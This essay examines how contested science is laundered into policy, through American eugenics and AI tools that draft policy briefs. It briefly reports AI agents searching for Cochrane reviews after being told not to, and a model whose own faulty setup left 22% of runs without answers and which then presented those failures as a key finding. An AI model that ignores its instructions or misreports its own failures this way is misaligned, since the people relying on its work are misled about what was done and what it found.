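# AI advisers and the laundering of contested science into public policy

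## What it means to launder a contested scientific claim

Most people who vote on a law, draft a regulation or decide a court case cannot check the science behind it themselves. They depend on intermediaries such as advisory committees, research offices, expert witnesses and, increasingly, AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system that finds, weighs or summarises evidence for people who make or draft public policy. A good intermediary passes on a claim together with its weaknesses. An intermediary launders a contested claim when it makes the claim look settled, so that readers can no longer see where it came from or who disputed it.

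A claim is contested if competent researchers disagree about it, or if the evidence for it is much weaker than its wording suggests. The second condition is needed because a whole field can agree on something it has barely tested. American eugenics is the best-documented example. Eugenics, a movement to alter human heredity by controlling who has children, was most influential between about 1900 and 1940. Its supporters gave American legislatures and courts a mostly unsound scientific case for compulsory sterilization and immigration quotas.

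### Fraud, error and simplification

Unlike fraud, laundering does not require anyone to know that the claim is false or the data invented. A researcher who slightly overstates a result, a reviewer who trusts the researcher and a clerk who trusts the reviewer can together launder a claim in good faith.

Laundering a claim also differs from fabricating references. Language models often cite works that do not exist, and *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes three official documents, including a White House health report, that rested partly on nonexistent research. Searching for a fabricated reference will turn up nothing, but a laundered claim usually passes that check because the works cited for it exist and contain something close to it.

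Laundering a scientific claim changes how well established it appears, whereas an honest error, such as a wrong sum or a mislabelled sample, is a mistake in the claim's content. A laundered claim may even turn out to be true, but an official who acted on it still had no way of knowing how much risk they were taking.

Simplification is harder to separate from laundering, because every summary leaves things out. "Smoking causes lung cancer" omits doses, margins of error and decades of argument, but a reader who checked the studies would be about as confident as before. The test is whether the missing material would lower an informed reader's confidence enough to affect the decision, and whether the reader has any way to find it. This is a matter of degree, so reasonable people will draw the line in different places.

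### American eugenics in brief

Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for what he called the science of improving stock. According to Wilson's *Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences*, Galton hoped the "more suitable races or strains of blood" would prevail over the others sooner than they otherwise would. American states were early to turn the idea into law. Pennsylvania's legislature passed a sterilization bill in 1905, but the governor vetoed it. Indiana enacted the world's first sterilization law in 1907, and 31 states followed, according to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*.

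The movement's scientific centre was the Eugenics Record Office (ERO) at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. The biologist Charles Davenport founded it in 1910 with money from Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington became its main funder in 1917. According to *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*, the office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924. Many of them went into asylums, orphanages and poorhouses to record physical, mental and moral traits, all of which the office took to be hereditary. Other families filled in questionnaires voluntarily, some out of pride in their ancestors. The office used this material to draw up pedigrees, family trees that marked who had which trait.

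Harry Laughlin, Davenport's superintendent, was a former agriculture teacher with a strong interest in breeding chickens and racehorses. He wrote a model sterilization law for states to copy. He also served as eugenics expert to the immigration committee of the House of Representatives, where he testified in favor of restricting immigration.

Two laws of 1924 matter most. The Immigration Act, or Johnson-Reed Act, capped arrivals from each country at 2% of the number of its natives living in the United States at the 1890 census, before most southern and eastern European immigrants had come. Virginia passed a sterilization law the same year, and the Supreme Court upheld it in Buck v. Bell in 1927. Thirty-two states had passed such laws by 1937. States sterilized about 60,000 people under them between 1907 and the 1970s, according to figures the historian Alexandra Stern presented to the National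 Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 2021. Germany's sterilization law of 1933 drew on the American ones, and according to Wilson, Germany sterilized about 400,000 people under it before the Second World War.

The laws rested on an empirical claim that the traits they listed passed from parent to child in a simple way, so that sterilization would make them rarer. About 70% of the traits named in American and Canadian sterilization laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health. The most frequent was "feeble-mindedness", a term used at the time for people whom doctors or officials judged mentally deficient. As Wilson explains, supporters mostly assumed that each trait followed the rules Gregor Mendel had found in peas and that it was dominant, meaning that one copy of a gene is enough to produce it. If a trait is recessive, a person needs two copies to show it, and most copies are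 in healthy carriers. For example, if a recessive condition affects one person in 10,000 and mating is random, about one person in 50 is a carrier, and sterilizing everyone who has the condition would leave 99% of the copies untouched. In fact, Huntington's disease is the only trait in the North American laws that follows Mendel's rules at all, and it appeared only in a 1942 amendment in Alberta.

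### The chain from judgement to law

A contested scientific claim goes through six steps, involving several people or institutions, on its way into law. All six steps appear in the historical record of eugenics.

1. **A judgement becomes a measurement.** Field workers formed opinions of people's minds and morals, and the opinions went into pedigrees and then into Laughlin's statistics.
2. **The claim gains endorsements.** Carnegie money, a research campus and the respect of most American scientists stood behind the ERO's output.
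3. **Critics drop out of view.** Thomas Hunt Morgan, Herbert Spencer Jennings and a few other American geneticists criticised the ERO's work openly. Most of their colleagues did not.
4. **A client chooses the claim.** The House committee had Laughlin as its expert, and Laughlin already favoured restriction.
5. **Officials accept it without checking.** Later reviewers found that Laughlin had badly misrepresented the ERO's records, but by then Congress had legislated.
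6. **A law or a court makes it final.** After Buck v. Bell a state could point to the Supreme Court, and had less need to point to the evidence.

Each of these steps is a normal part of government. Officials have to count things, consult experts, summarise, commission advice, trust some of it and decide. The harm comes from losing information at each handover, such as the doubts of the person who made the first judgement. The steps do not always come in this order. A client who wants a particular answer may start the process by paying for the measurement.

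### Authority from citation alone

Researchers have the best measurements of the middle of the chain, where endorsements accumulate and critics drop out of view. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through every English-language paper that stated it in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The claim was that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg found 242 papers addressing the claim, with 675 citations among them, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

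Only ten of the papers in the comparison had original data on the point. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. Biopsies typically contain thousands of muscle fibres, but 28 of these patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the original data. Later authors left out the critical results, which nobody rebutted. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also left them out, though it had published two of the critical papers itself.

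Greenberg distinguished three distortions. Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. In this network, 95% of citation chains ran through four review articles by one research group. The third distortion is invention, most strikingly when citation turns a hypothesis into a fact. For example, one paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that they come first. Greenberg also obtained nine government-funded grant proposals and found bias or invention in eight of them.

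When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors acknowledged the critical work, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This is good evidence that selective citation produced the apparent consensus. It doesn't show whether the claim is true, since Greenberg ran no experiments to test it, and a study of one claim in one specialty can't show how common the pattern is. Greenberg's explanation also matters for the definition of laundering, because it doesn't require anyone to have planned the result. Many of the authors may never have known of the critical data, and it was safer for each of them to repeat the accepted view than to question it.

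### How much evidence is enough

Laundering hides some judgments that evidence alone cannot settle. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a factory tester should demand much more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This is true even if the statistics are identical, because a mistake about the drug would do more harm.

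Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the idea from the final verdict to the research that precedes it. Her examples are animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer. For a given experiment, a stricter threshold for statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Scientists face similar choices when they pick a method, classify a doubtful piece of data or interpret the results, and the public officials who use the finding never see those choices. In her account, values bear on how much evidence to require, but wanting a claim to be true does not count as evidence for it.

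Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding how to act, which requires values, from deciding what to believe, which he thought does not require moral or political ones. Philosophers still disagree about whether these objections succeed. If Rudner and Douglas are right, officials need to know what threshold the scientists used and why, and if Jeffrey is right, they need the probability. A laundered claim omits both, so the dispute matters less for policy advice than one might expect. Sterilization cannot be relied on to be reversible, so Rudner's reasoning would require very strong evidence for the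 claim that a person would pass on a defect.

### Who answers for the decision

Officials can launder their own responsibility as well as scientific claims. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it but fears her colleagues' anger, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way. When people complain, she answers that the committee decided.

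In their definition, people launder their agency when they are morally responsible for some matter, give another person or process a causal part in it, and credit that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures their own part, so they fail to account properly for what happens. That failure separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who expects the same vote but appoints the committee out of a real commitment to shared government owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she delegated.

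One of their cases combines both kinds of laundering. Houston's school district used scores from a statistical system called EVAAS to remove teachers it considered ineffective, and defended the scores as a reliable measure of student progress. Student progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that rankings of teachers from such models are unstable even under the best conditions. The district did not correct individual teachers' scores because correcting even one would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district. The system turned a disputed inference into a number, and the district offered that number in place of its own reasons.

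Rubel and colleagues leave open how far agency laundering must be intentional, though they think their definition allows for inadvertent cases. Agency laundering can also occur without the laundering of claims, as when a chair uses a committee to avoid responsibility for a decision that involves no science. Conversely, a minister may take full responsibility for a policy that rests on a laundered claim.

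The nearest equivalent inside AI systems is *semantic laundering*. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses the term for cases in which a poorly supported statement passes through a trusted interface and the system then treats it as an observation. For instance, an AI agent may consult a second language model through a software tool and give that model's answer the same standing as a database record. The mistake is to treat the way information arrived as a reason to believe it. The argument concerns system design, and whether the resulting errors reach policy documents is a separate, empirical question.

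### What the eugenics case can and cannot support

American eugenics is a useful precedent because its records are open and its outcome is known. Historians can read the ERO's files, the testimony to Congress and the court judgments. In California, Stern found more than 20,000 patient records and forms from 1919 to 1952. AI advisers are too new for anyone to have traced their influence on a law to its effects decades later.

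The precedent has serious limits, most obviously that prejudice, as well as laundering, contributed to what followed. In *Statement on Eugenics Research*, Isaacs (2020) apologised as president of the Carnegie Institution for having empowered researchers who bent science to justify "their own racist and ableist prejudices". When Galton called some races "more suitable", he made a value judgement that no data could have established. Better statistics would have taken an argument away from the supporters of sterilization and quotas, but many of them would have wanted the policies anyway.

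Eugenics also had mainstream support. Turda (2022), in *Legacies of eugenics*, describes it as a political project in the name of science, supported on both left and right, and denies that it deviated from the scientific norm of its day. The Carnegie Institution's own reviewers did not conclude that the research lacked scientific merit until 1935, and the ERO stayed open until 1939. This suggests that a faithful summary of expert opinion is not enough protection. In 1915 such a summary would probably have favoured eugenics, and a reader would have had to examine the field workers' methods to see the problems.

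The intermediaries differ too. Laughlin was one man with a cause, and his critics could have named him. A single AI model can supply summaries to many offices at once, and it has no comparable career or public record for critics to examine. Historians study eugenics because it ended badly, so the case can show how a contested claim became law, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens or how often the claim turns out to be right.

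## How an AI adviser produces a policy brief, and where governments use one

An AI adviser usually produces a policy brief, a short document that sets out the evidence on a question for a minister or senior official. The methodical way to prepare one is through evidence synthesis, searching for all the studies on the question, appraising them and combining their results. The strictest form of evidence synthesis is the systematic review, in which researchers fix their methods in advance and document every step so that others can check their work.

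An AI adviser follows much the same steps as a human reviewer. It frames the question, retrieves and screens documents, extracts and weighs their findings, and drafts the text. Some tools do only one or two of these steps and leave the rest to a person. Others turn a typed question into a finished text in minutes, and may leave no record of the judgements made along the way.

### From a minister's question to a finished brief

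Suppose an education minister wants to know whether a national ban on phones in secondary schools would improve pupils' mental health. (The case and its numbers are invented.) An official asks an AI adviser, and the minister receives a one-page brief the same afternoon.

The official first frames the question as "Do school phone bans improve mental health?" This wording leaves out exam results, bullying and the cost of enforcement, and doesn't specify what to compare a ban with. If most schools already restrict phones, the minister needs to know how a national ban compares with those restrictions, but many studies may compare a ban with no rules at all. The brief doesn't show the minister the other questions the official could have asked. AI can also influence how the question is framed. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026)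 reports that researchers in a pilot for the UK Foreign Office used a general chat tool more often to clarify the question than for any other task.

Next, the tool retrieves documents. Someone has to choose which databases it searches and what counts as a match. For example, *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT), describes the department's prototype, which discards any paper that lacks a title or an abstract. The rule is reasonable for software that works from abstracts, but it could remove a local authority's report on its own phone ban. General chatbots search the web, but not systematically, as Soares-Weiser points out in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*. Soares-Weiser is chief executive of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health. The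 minister can look up the documents the brief cites but has no way to notice the ones the search missed.

The choice of search tool can greatly change which evidence a review finds. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, gave two junior researchers the same brief on how new technology affects economic growth, but only one used AI tools. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two reviews cited 38 different works between them, with only four in common. The same question typed into Google Scholar and into Elicit, an AI research tool, produced first pages with no papers in common. The researchers' own choices also contributed to the difference between the reviews, and without a second human-only review it is impossible to say how much of it came from the AI.

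Suppose the search on phone bans returns 900 documents, and a model cuts them to 40 using only their titles and abstracts. It has to decide, for example, whether studies of primary schools or of sleep are relevant. Older screening software only changes the order in which a reviewer reads the abstracts, and the reviewer still decides which documents to keep. Generative tools can make that decision themselves. This may make screening more consistent, because two people often apply the same criteria slightly differently. However, unless the tool keeps a list of the 860 rejected documents with reasons, neither the official nor the minister can check whether it applied the criteria well.

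The model then extracts the findings. One of the 40 studies found less anxiety among girls after a ban, no change among boys and no clear change overall. If the extraction form has one space for the result, the model must pick one of the three. A reader could find the other two by opening the study, and a citation to the exact page makes that much quicker. The developers of Policy Atlas, an evidence tool for British officials, found that different documents need different forms. Their first version suited single studies but handled systematic reviews badly, so they built a separate process for reviews.

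Weighing the findings matters most for a contested claim, because it determines how the brief treats conflicting studies. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes in unusual detail how software can do this. At first a language model gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the model chose them. In the current version, a model reads only the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category. Each category has a base score, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Simple rules then adjust the score, for instance by lowering it for causal studies with small samples. Users see the category and the model's reason for choosing it.

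Policy Atlas also scores whole groups of similar policies. It takes the highest qualifying category score in the group and caps it if, for example, the group rests on a single study or has little evidence. The developers list no cap for studies that contradict each other, so a group of studies that disagree about phone bans could score as high as a group that agrees. The category also describes a study's type, and only roughly how well the researchers carried it out. A title and abstract would probably have revealed little of what was wrong with the Eugenics Record Office's family studies.

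Finally, the model drafts the text. It might write, "Evidence from 40 studies suggests that phone bans improve pupils' mental health." Forty studies did pass the screening, and some reported an improvement. But only six compared schools with and without a ban, and those six disagreed. Nobody has invented a source or lied, but the draft launders the claim by giving the minister a confident sentence with a large number in it and leaving out the disagreement.

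### The argument from speed

A human team can make all the same mistakes and takes much longer. In medicine, a systematic review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. Two or three people may have to screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts before they read any paper in full. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they appeared.

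The problem grows with the literature. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the number of studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, was equal to about 60% of the indexed literature in its first assessment and around 15% in its sixth. Part of the drop may come from IPCC authors choosing better papers, but the volume of research also makes them more likely to overlook something important.

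Nesta, the British foundation that develops Policy Atlas, needed a team of specialists and two years to compare more than 30 policies for reducing obesity by their likely impact, cost and quality of evidence. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* argues that policy timetables rarely allow for such work, so officials rule options in or out before anyone has checked the evidence. If that is right, an AI brief should often be compared with a hurried search by one official, or no search at all, rather than with a systematic review. An imperfect AI brief could then be an improvement, provided its readers know it is imperfect.

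Speed could also make advice easier to correct. A team that needs a year for a review will not repeat it whenever a new study appears, but software could update the review continuously. Tools that handle many languages could bring in research that English-speaking reviewers now miss.

The measured savings are smaller than the promised ones. Nesta describes weeks of analysis done in minutes. In the Behavioural Insights Team's early 2024 test, the AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the human one 117.75, a saving of 23%. AI cut the time for analysing the papers by more than half. However, the government departments that commissioned the reviews judged the AI-assisted first draft weaker, and it needed 27 hours of revision, against about 18 for the human draft. The test had only one researcher on each side, so it can't show how much a typical department would save, and newer tools are faster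 and better. Human checking also limits the saving, so a department can always save more time by checking less.

### Tools in the British government and elsewhere

*AI tools as science policy advisers?* (Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* when ChatGPT was less than a year old. It describes two main uses for AI in science advice, synthesising evidence and drafting policy briefs, and calls for safeguards and human oversight in both. Tyler, a former science adviser in the House of Commons, recalled in an interview for Velocity of Content's *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024) how long it took to scope new inquiries for select committees, and said he would have loved to have ChatGPT for it.

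Officials now use AI for both tasks. The British government's AI incubator built Redbox, a secure chat tool that more than 6,000 civil servants used. According to the Institute for Government, Redbox was shown at a 2024 civil service event analysing a document on problems with the electricity grid and summarising a regulator's ideas for solving them. Singapore's government has a similar tool, Pair Chat, which helps officials do research, generate ideas and write emails.

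The incubator retired Redbox in 2025 because departments could by then use commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. These general assistants probably matter more for science advice than any of the specialised tools. An official who asks one for a brief may get all six steps in a single answer, with no separate record of the search, the screening or the weighing.

The specialised tools are used for narrower tasks. The table combines their developers' descriptions from *Building better government* (an official page on the incubator's products), Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, and the accounts from DBT and Nesta.

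| Tool | What it does | Reported use | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Sorts replies to public consultations into themes | Tests on 26 live consultations | Government analysts |
| Parlex | Finds relevant debates, parliamentary questions and committee hearings | More than 700 active users | The official using it |
| Lex | Searches and summarises legislation | Open to the public | The user, with citations to the law |
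| Scout | Summarises documents on major government projects and points out risks | Beta testing | Expert reviewers |
| DBT Assist | Checks draft submissions to ministers, among other tasks | In use at DBT | The official whose name is on the submission |
| DBT evidence prototype | Finds research papers and lists them in a table | Tests by selected analysts in 2025 | The analysts |
| Policy Atlas | Finds, screens, scores and summarises research and policy documents | Pilots with about 100 officials by September 2026 | The official using it |

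Only the DBT prototype and Policy Atlas search the scientific literature, and the prototype stops before weighing the findings. Policy Atlas covers every step after the framing. It searches OpenAlex, a database of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents.

With most of these tools, the person who asks for the output also checks it. Dennen and Chernbumroong, who work on DBT Assist, say officials need to see where information comes from because their own names go on the submissions. The tool therefore cites its sources by page. This makes checking easier and keeps responsibility with a named person, but it doesn't ensure the person has the time or knowledge to check.

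DBT Assist also shows how AI could counter laundering. Its Submissions Checker reviews a draft before it goes to the minister, and one policy adviser praised the way it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". A checker like this could prompt the drafter to state which of the 40 phone studies had a comparison group. But one user's praise is weak evidence that the tool works reliably.

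Public funders are paying for more of this work. In October 2025 the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) began a five-year, £11.5 million project to build AI-assisted evidence synthesis for policymakers. According to UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, the project is part of an international effort, with $126 million in commitments, to keep syntheses up to date as new research appears.

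### How well AI systems do the work

The most direct test compares AI conclusions with expert ones. Researchers at Princeton built SciConBench, a set of about 9,100 questions from Cochrane reviews. As Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, explains, AI agents searched the web and wrote a paragraph answering each question. The researchers then split each paragraph into single facts and compared them with Cochrane's conclusion. Precision measures how many of the AI's facts the Cochrane conclusion supports. Recall measures how many of Cochrane's key facts the AI included. The overall score, called F1, combines the two:

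F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect answer scores 1. An answer with half of its facts supported and a quarter of the key facts included would score about 0.33.

Some agents looked for the Cochrane reviews even after the researchers had told them not to, so the researchers blocked the reviews and pages that might reveal their conclusions. With these blocked, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. Agents did better with unrestricted access, partly because they could find the reviews' conclusions. The restricted test is closer to what happens when an official asks a question that no systematic review has covered.

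The team also examined three products that the public or doctors already use, this time without hiding the reviews. At least one statement contradicted Cochrane in 50.8% of the conclusions from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, 56.3% of those from Google's AI Overview, and 59.0% of those from its AI Mode. A single contradiction may be minor, and Cochrane's conclusion may itself be out of date. OpenAI's o3-deep-research is also an old model by late 2026. Still, these products often failed to reproduce the expert answer correctly when it was available to them, which points to a problem in weighing or drafting rather than retrieval.

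People who produce briefs for government have reported mixed results with AI. In the Foreign Office pilot, researchers used AI tools on 19 products between October 2024 and April 2025. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of those on the quality of the output, 22% were positive, 28% negative and the rest mixed. They found the tools more useful for the early stages of research than for judging sources or writing. The tools' ability to find sources has improved faster. Avis and colleagues cite two experiments. In the first, in 2023, two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist. In the second, two years later, a version with a research tool was very effective at finding real and influential papers.

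Conclusions that look similar can also hide a disagreement. In the Behavioural Insights Team's test, both reviews named six ways technology affects growth, and the team counted four as thematically similar. Under one of the four, "cost barriers", the human review found that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower barriers for smaller firms. A minister might base quite different policies on the two findings.

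The newest models still have trouble with judgement. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A similar error in a policy brief would present a fault in a study as evidence for or against a policy.

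Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another's brief. Epoch's tasks are not policy briefs, but choosing the key findings is a large part of writing one.

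Cochrane is testing AI inside real systematic reviews. It received 48 submissions from developers in late 2025 and dropped two of the nine finalists because it found no public evaluations of them. An advisory group ranked the other seven and chose the top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The study covers 10 to 15 updates of existing reviews and compares conventional work with partly and fully automated work, according to slides published by the National Academies. The researchers can drop tools that do badly and add new ones as they go. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026. Because the question in an update is already set, the study will probably reveal more about screening and extraction than about framing.

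## How a disputed judgement becomes a number

An AI adviser that extracts findings from documents can only pass on what somebody chose to record. If whoever recorded it turned a doubtful judgement into a percentage, the adviser can copy the percentage perfectly and still mislead a minister. Harry Laughlin's evidence on immigrants is a useful example because he explained his method to Congress and gave enough figures for anyone to repeat the calculation.

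### Quota fulfilment

In 1920, Laughlin gave the House immigration committee a list of percentages by nationality in *Biological aspects of immigration*. Representative William Vaile replied that the percentages would be valuable only when compared with each nationality's share of the community. Vaile was right, because a group that makes up a tenth of the population should supply about a tenth of hospital patients if its members are no more prone to illness than anyone else.

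In November 1922, Laughlin (1923), in *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, offered the committee a measure that took population into account. He called it quota fulfilment:

quota fulfilment = inmates found ÷ inmates expected × 100

The expected number is the group's share of the American population multiplied by the total number of inmates. A result of 100% means the group's share of inmates equals its share of the population, and 200% means it is twice as large. The idea is reasonable, and epidemiologists still compare observed cases with expected ones, though they normally adjust the expected number for age and sex.

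Laughlin illustrated the method with Italian immigrants in hospitals for the insane. The 1910 census had counted 1,343,125 people of Italian birth, or 1.46% of the population. His survey covered 93 hospitals, which held 84,106 inmates on 1 January 1921. He expected 1.46% of these inmates, or 1,228, to be Italian-born. He found 1,938, and told the committee that this was 157.53% of the expected number.

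In fact, 1,938 divided by 1,228 gives 157.82%. Laughlin had instead divided two percentages that he had already rounded. The 1,938 inmates were 2.30% of the total, and 2.30 ÷ 1.46 = 1.5753. The rounded figures show only that the ratio lies between about 156.7% and 158.4%. The mistake is tiny and doesn't affect the comparison, but it shows that the two decimal places were meaningless. Chance alone would make a count of this size vary by nearly 90 inmates either way, which moves the ratio by about seven percentage points.

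### Recalculating the figure

In *Flaws in Eugenics Research*, Allen criticises Laughlin for comparing a 1921 inmate count with the 1910 census, when southern and eastern Europeans were a smaller part of the population. The 1920 census, taken exactly a year before his survey, would have been a much better match. Altreitalie's *Foreign-Born Population by Country of Birth* gives 1,610,113 Italian-born residents for that year, about 1.52% of roughly 106 million people. At that share, Laughlin should have expected about 1,280 Italian-born inmates, and the ratio of actual to expected inmates falls to about 151%. Using the wrong census was a fault, but it explains only a small part of the excess for Italians.

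Age probably matters much more. Hospitals for the insane held few children, but children made up a large part of the general population. Most Italian immigrants had arrived as adults or grown up since, and any children they had in the United States counted as native-born. Laughlin therefore compared a mostly adult group with a population that included many children. The census totals above don't give ages, so the last three rows of this table use assumed shares of people aged 15 or older, with 68% for all Americans and three different values for the Italian-born.

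| Population used for comparison | Italian-born share | Expected inmates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910, all ages (Laughlin's choice) | 1.46% | 1,228 | 158% |
| 1920, all ages | 1.52% | about 1,280 | 151% |
| 1920, aged 15 and over, if 85% of the Italian-born were (assumed) | 1.90% | about 1,600 | 121% |
| 1920, aged 15 and over, if 90% were (assumed) | 2.01% | about 1,690 | 114% |
| 1920, aged 15 and over, if 95% were (assumed) | 2.12% | about 1,790 | 108% |

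Under any of these assumptions, age accounts for more than half of the excess that remains after the change of census. The adjustment is rough because it treats everyone over 15 alike. Older adults were more likely to be in hospital than younger ones, so if Italian-born adults were younger than other adults, a full adjustment would raise the ratio again.

Laughlin knew of comparisons that allowed for age. His 1920 evidence included a comparison of the foreign-born share of the insane with the foreign-born share of people aged ten and over. Federal statisticians had also calculated hospital admission rates for native and foreign-born whites of the same age in 1910.

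Geography may explain much of what is left. According to Allen, the inmate data came mainly from northeastern states, where southern and eastern Europeans mostly lived. Even without an age adjustment, Laughlin's ratio would fall to 100% if Italian-born people made up 2.30% of the population these hospitals served, and their share of New York State's population was well above that. Laughlin knew of this objection. In *H. Laughlin's letter to I. Fisher in response to E. Cheever's criticisms* (1924), he told the economist Irving Fisher that he had answered critics on "the state quotas and representative sampling" and had also made tables excluding Black Americans from both the population and the inmate counts.

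### Who ended up in an institution

Laughlin wanted to know how common certain conditions were in each group, but he counted people in institutions. A simple identity connects the two:

inmates ÷ population = (people with the condition ÷ population) × (inmates ÷ people with the condition)

Quota fulfilment compares groups on the left-hand side. It shows how common the condition is only if the last fraction, the proportion of affected people who are in an institution, is the same for every group.

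Laughlin's own testimony gives a reason to doubt this. He estimated that only about 5% of the "feeble-minded" people who needed custodial care were getting it from their states, and that families looked after the rest. If the condition is equally common in two groups, but state institutions hold 5% of the affected people in one and 8% in the other, the second group will have 60% more inmates per head. A careless reader will conclude that it has 60% more "feeble-mindedness". Immigrants who had come alone had no relatives nearby to look after them, so they may well have been more likely to end up in institutions.

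Laughlin's survey also left out private institutions, where richer and longer-established families could send their relatives. The geneticist Herbert Spencer Jennings and another critic, Rufus Lutz, both pointed this out, according to *'Not the Race of Dante'* (Mezzano, 2009), a history of how race science influenced policy on Italian immigration. Lutz told the House committee that the mistake "affects the accuracy of every quota fulfillment figure in the report".

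He was right, though the effect may have been modest for insanity. If private hospitals had held another 5% of patients and none of them were Italian (both assumed), the original 158% would have fallen to about 150%. The effect could have been much larger for conditions that families more often dealt with privately.

### From inmates to heredity

Even a perfect count of mental illness would not have shown that Italians inherited it. Poverty, alcohol and syphilis all put people in asylums, and immigrants often lived in worse conditions than natives.

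Laughlin asserted the link to heredity before he presented any results. He told the committee that "racial degeneracy" was a primary cause of social inadequacy, his term for the condition of people who could not support themselves and needed care. He then measured degeneracy by the number of inmates. This made any group with many inmates degenerate by definition, so no result could have counted against the theory.

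For some conditions, Laughlin did consider other explanations. He found that immigrants had a quota fulfilment of 24.62% for physical deformity, while the native-born children of immigrants had one of 364.21%, nearly 15 times as high. He pointed out that deformed and crippled people entered institutions at about age ten on average, and that adult immigrants who broke down physically were more likely to go to an institution for the dependent. He blamed most of the children's high figure on dangerous work and surroundings, and said that the numbers would "only suggest rather than prove" a weakness of stock.

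This reasoning is good, and it also applies to hospitals that took mostly adults. But for mental and social conditions, Laughlin concluded that recent immigrants had inferior qualities "of a constitutional nature" which education could not bring up to the American average. The same method sometimes produced results that favoured immigrants. He took their low figure for deafness, 19.77%, as a sign of good hearing. But many institutions for the deaf were schools, which adult immigrants had no reason to attend.

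Jennings made a different objection, to the policy that Laughlin's numbers supported. Congress was considering whether to base immigration quotas on the 1890 census instead of the 1910 one. As Mezzano recounts, Jennings calculated in January 1924 that the change would reduce the number of criminal, tubercular and "feeble-minded" immigrants but proportionately increase the number who were insane, epileptic or dependent, so the total would stay practically the same. Jennings also attributed the differences between national groups to environment and culture, and warned that all such statistics were uncertain.

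The calculation is a stronger argument than the warnings because it holds even if the national differences are real and hereditary. Using the 1890 census would have made some conditions more common among new arrivals, including insanity, which Laughlin had used to illustrate his method. A legislator who cared only about keeping out the sick and dependent therefore had no reason to prefer that census.

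### Field notes and intelligence tests

Laughlin at least counted real patients. The Eugenics Record Office's family records often relied on much weaker evidence. Its field workers could seldom interview relatives from more than two or three generations back, according to Allen, and few doctors or hospitals of the time kept systematic records. For example, a field worker might ask an elderly neighbour about someone's long-dead grandfather, hear that he had been "slow" and record him as "feeble-minded". On a pedigree chart, that entry looked the same as one for a living person whom a doctor had examined, so anyone who later counted the entries gave both the same weight.

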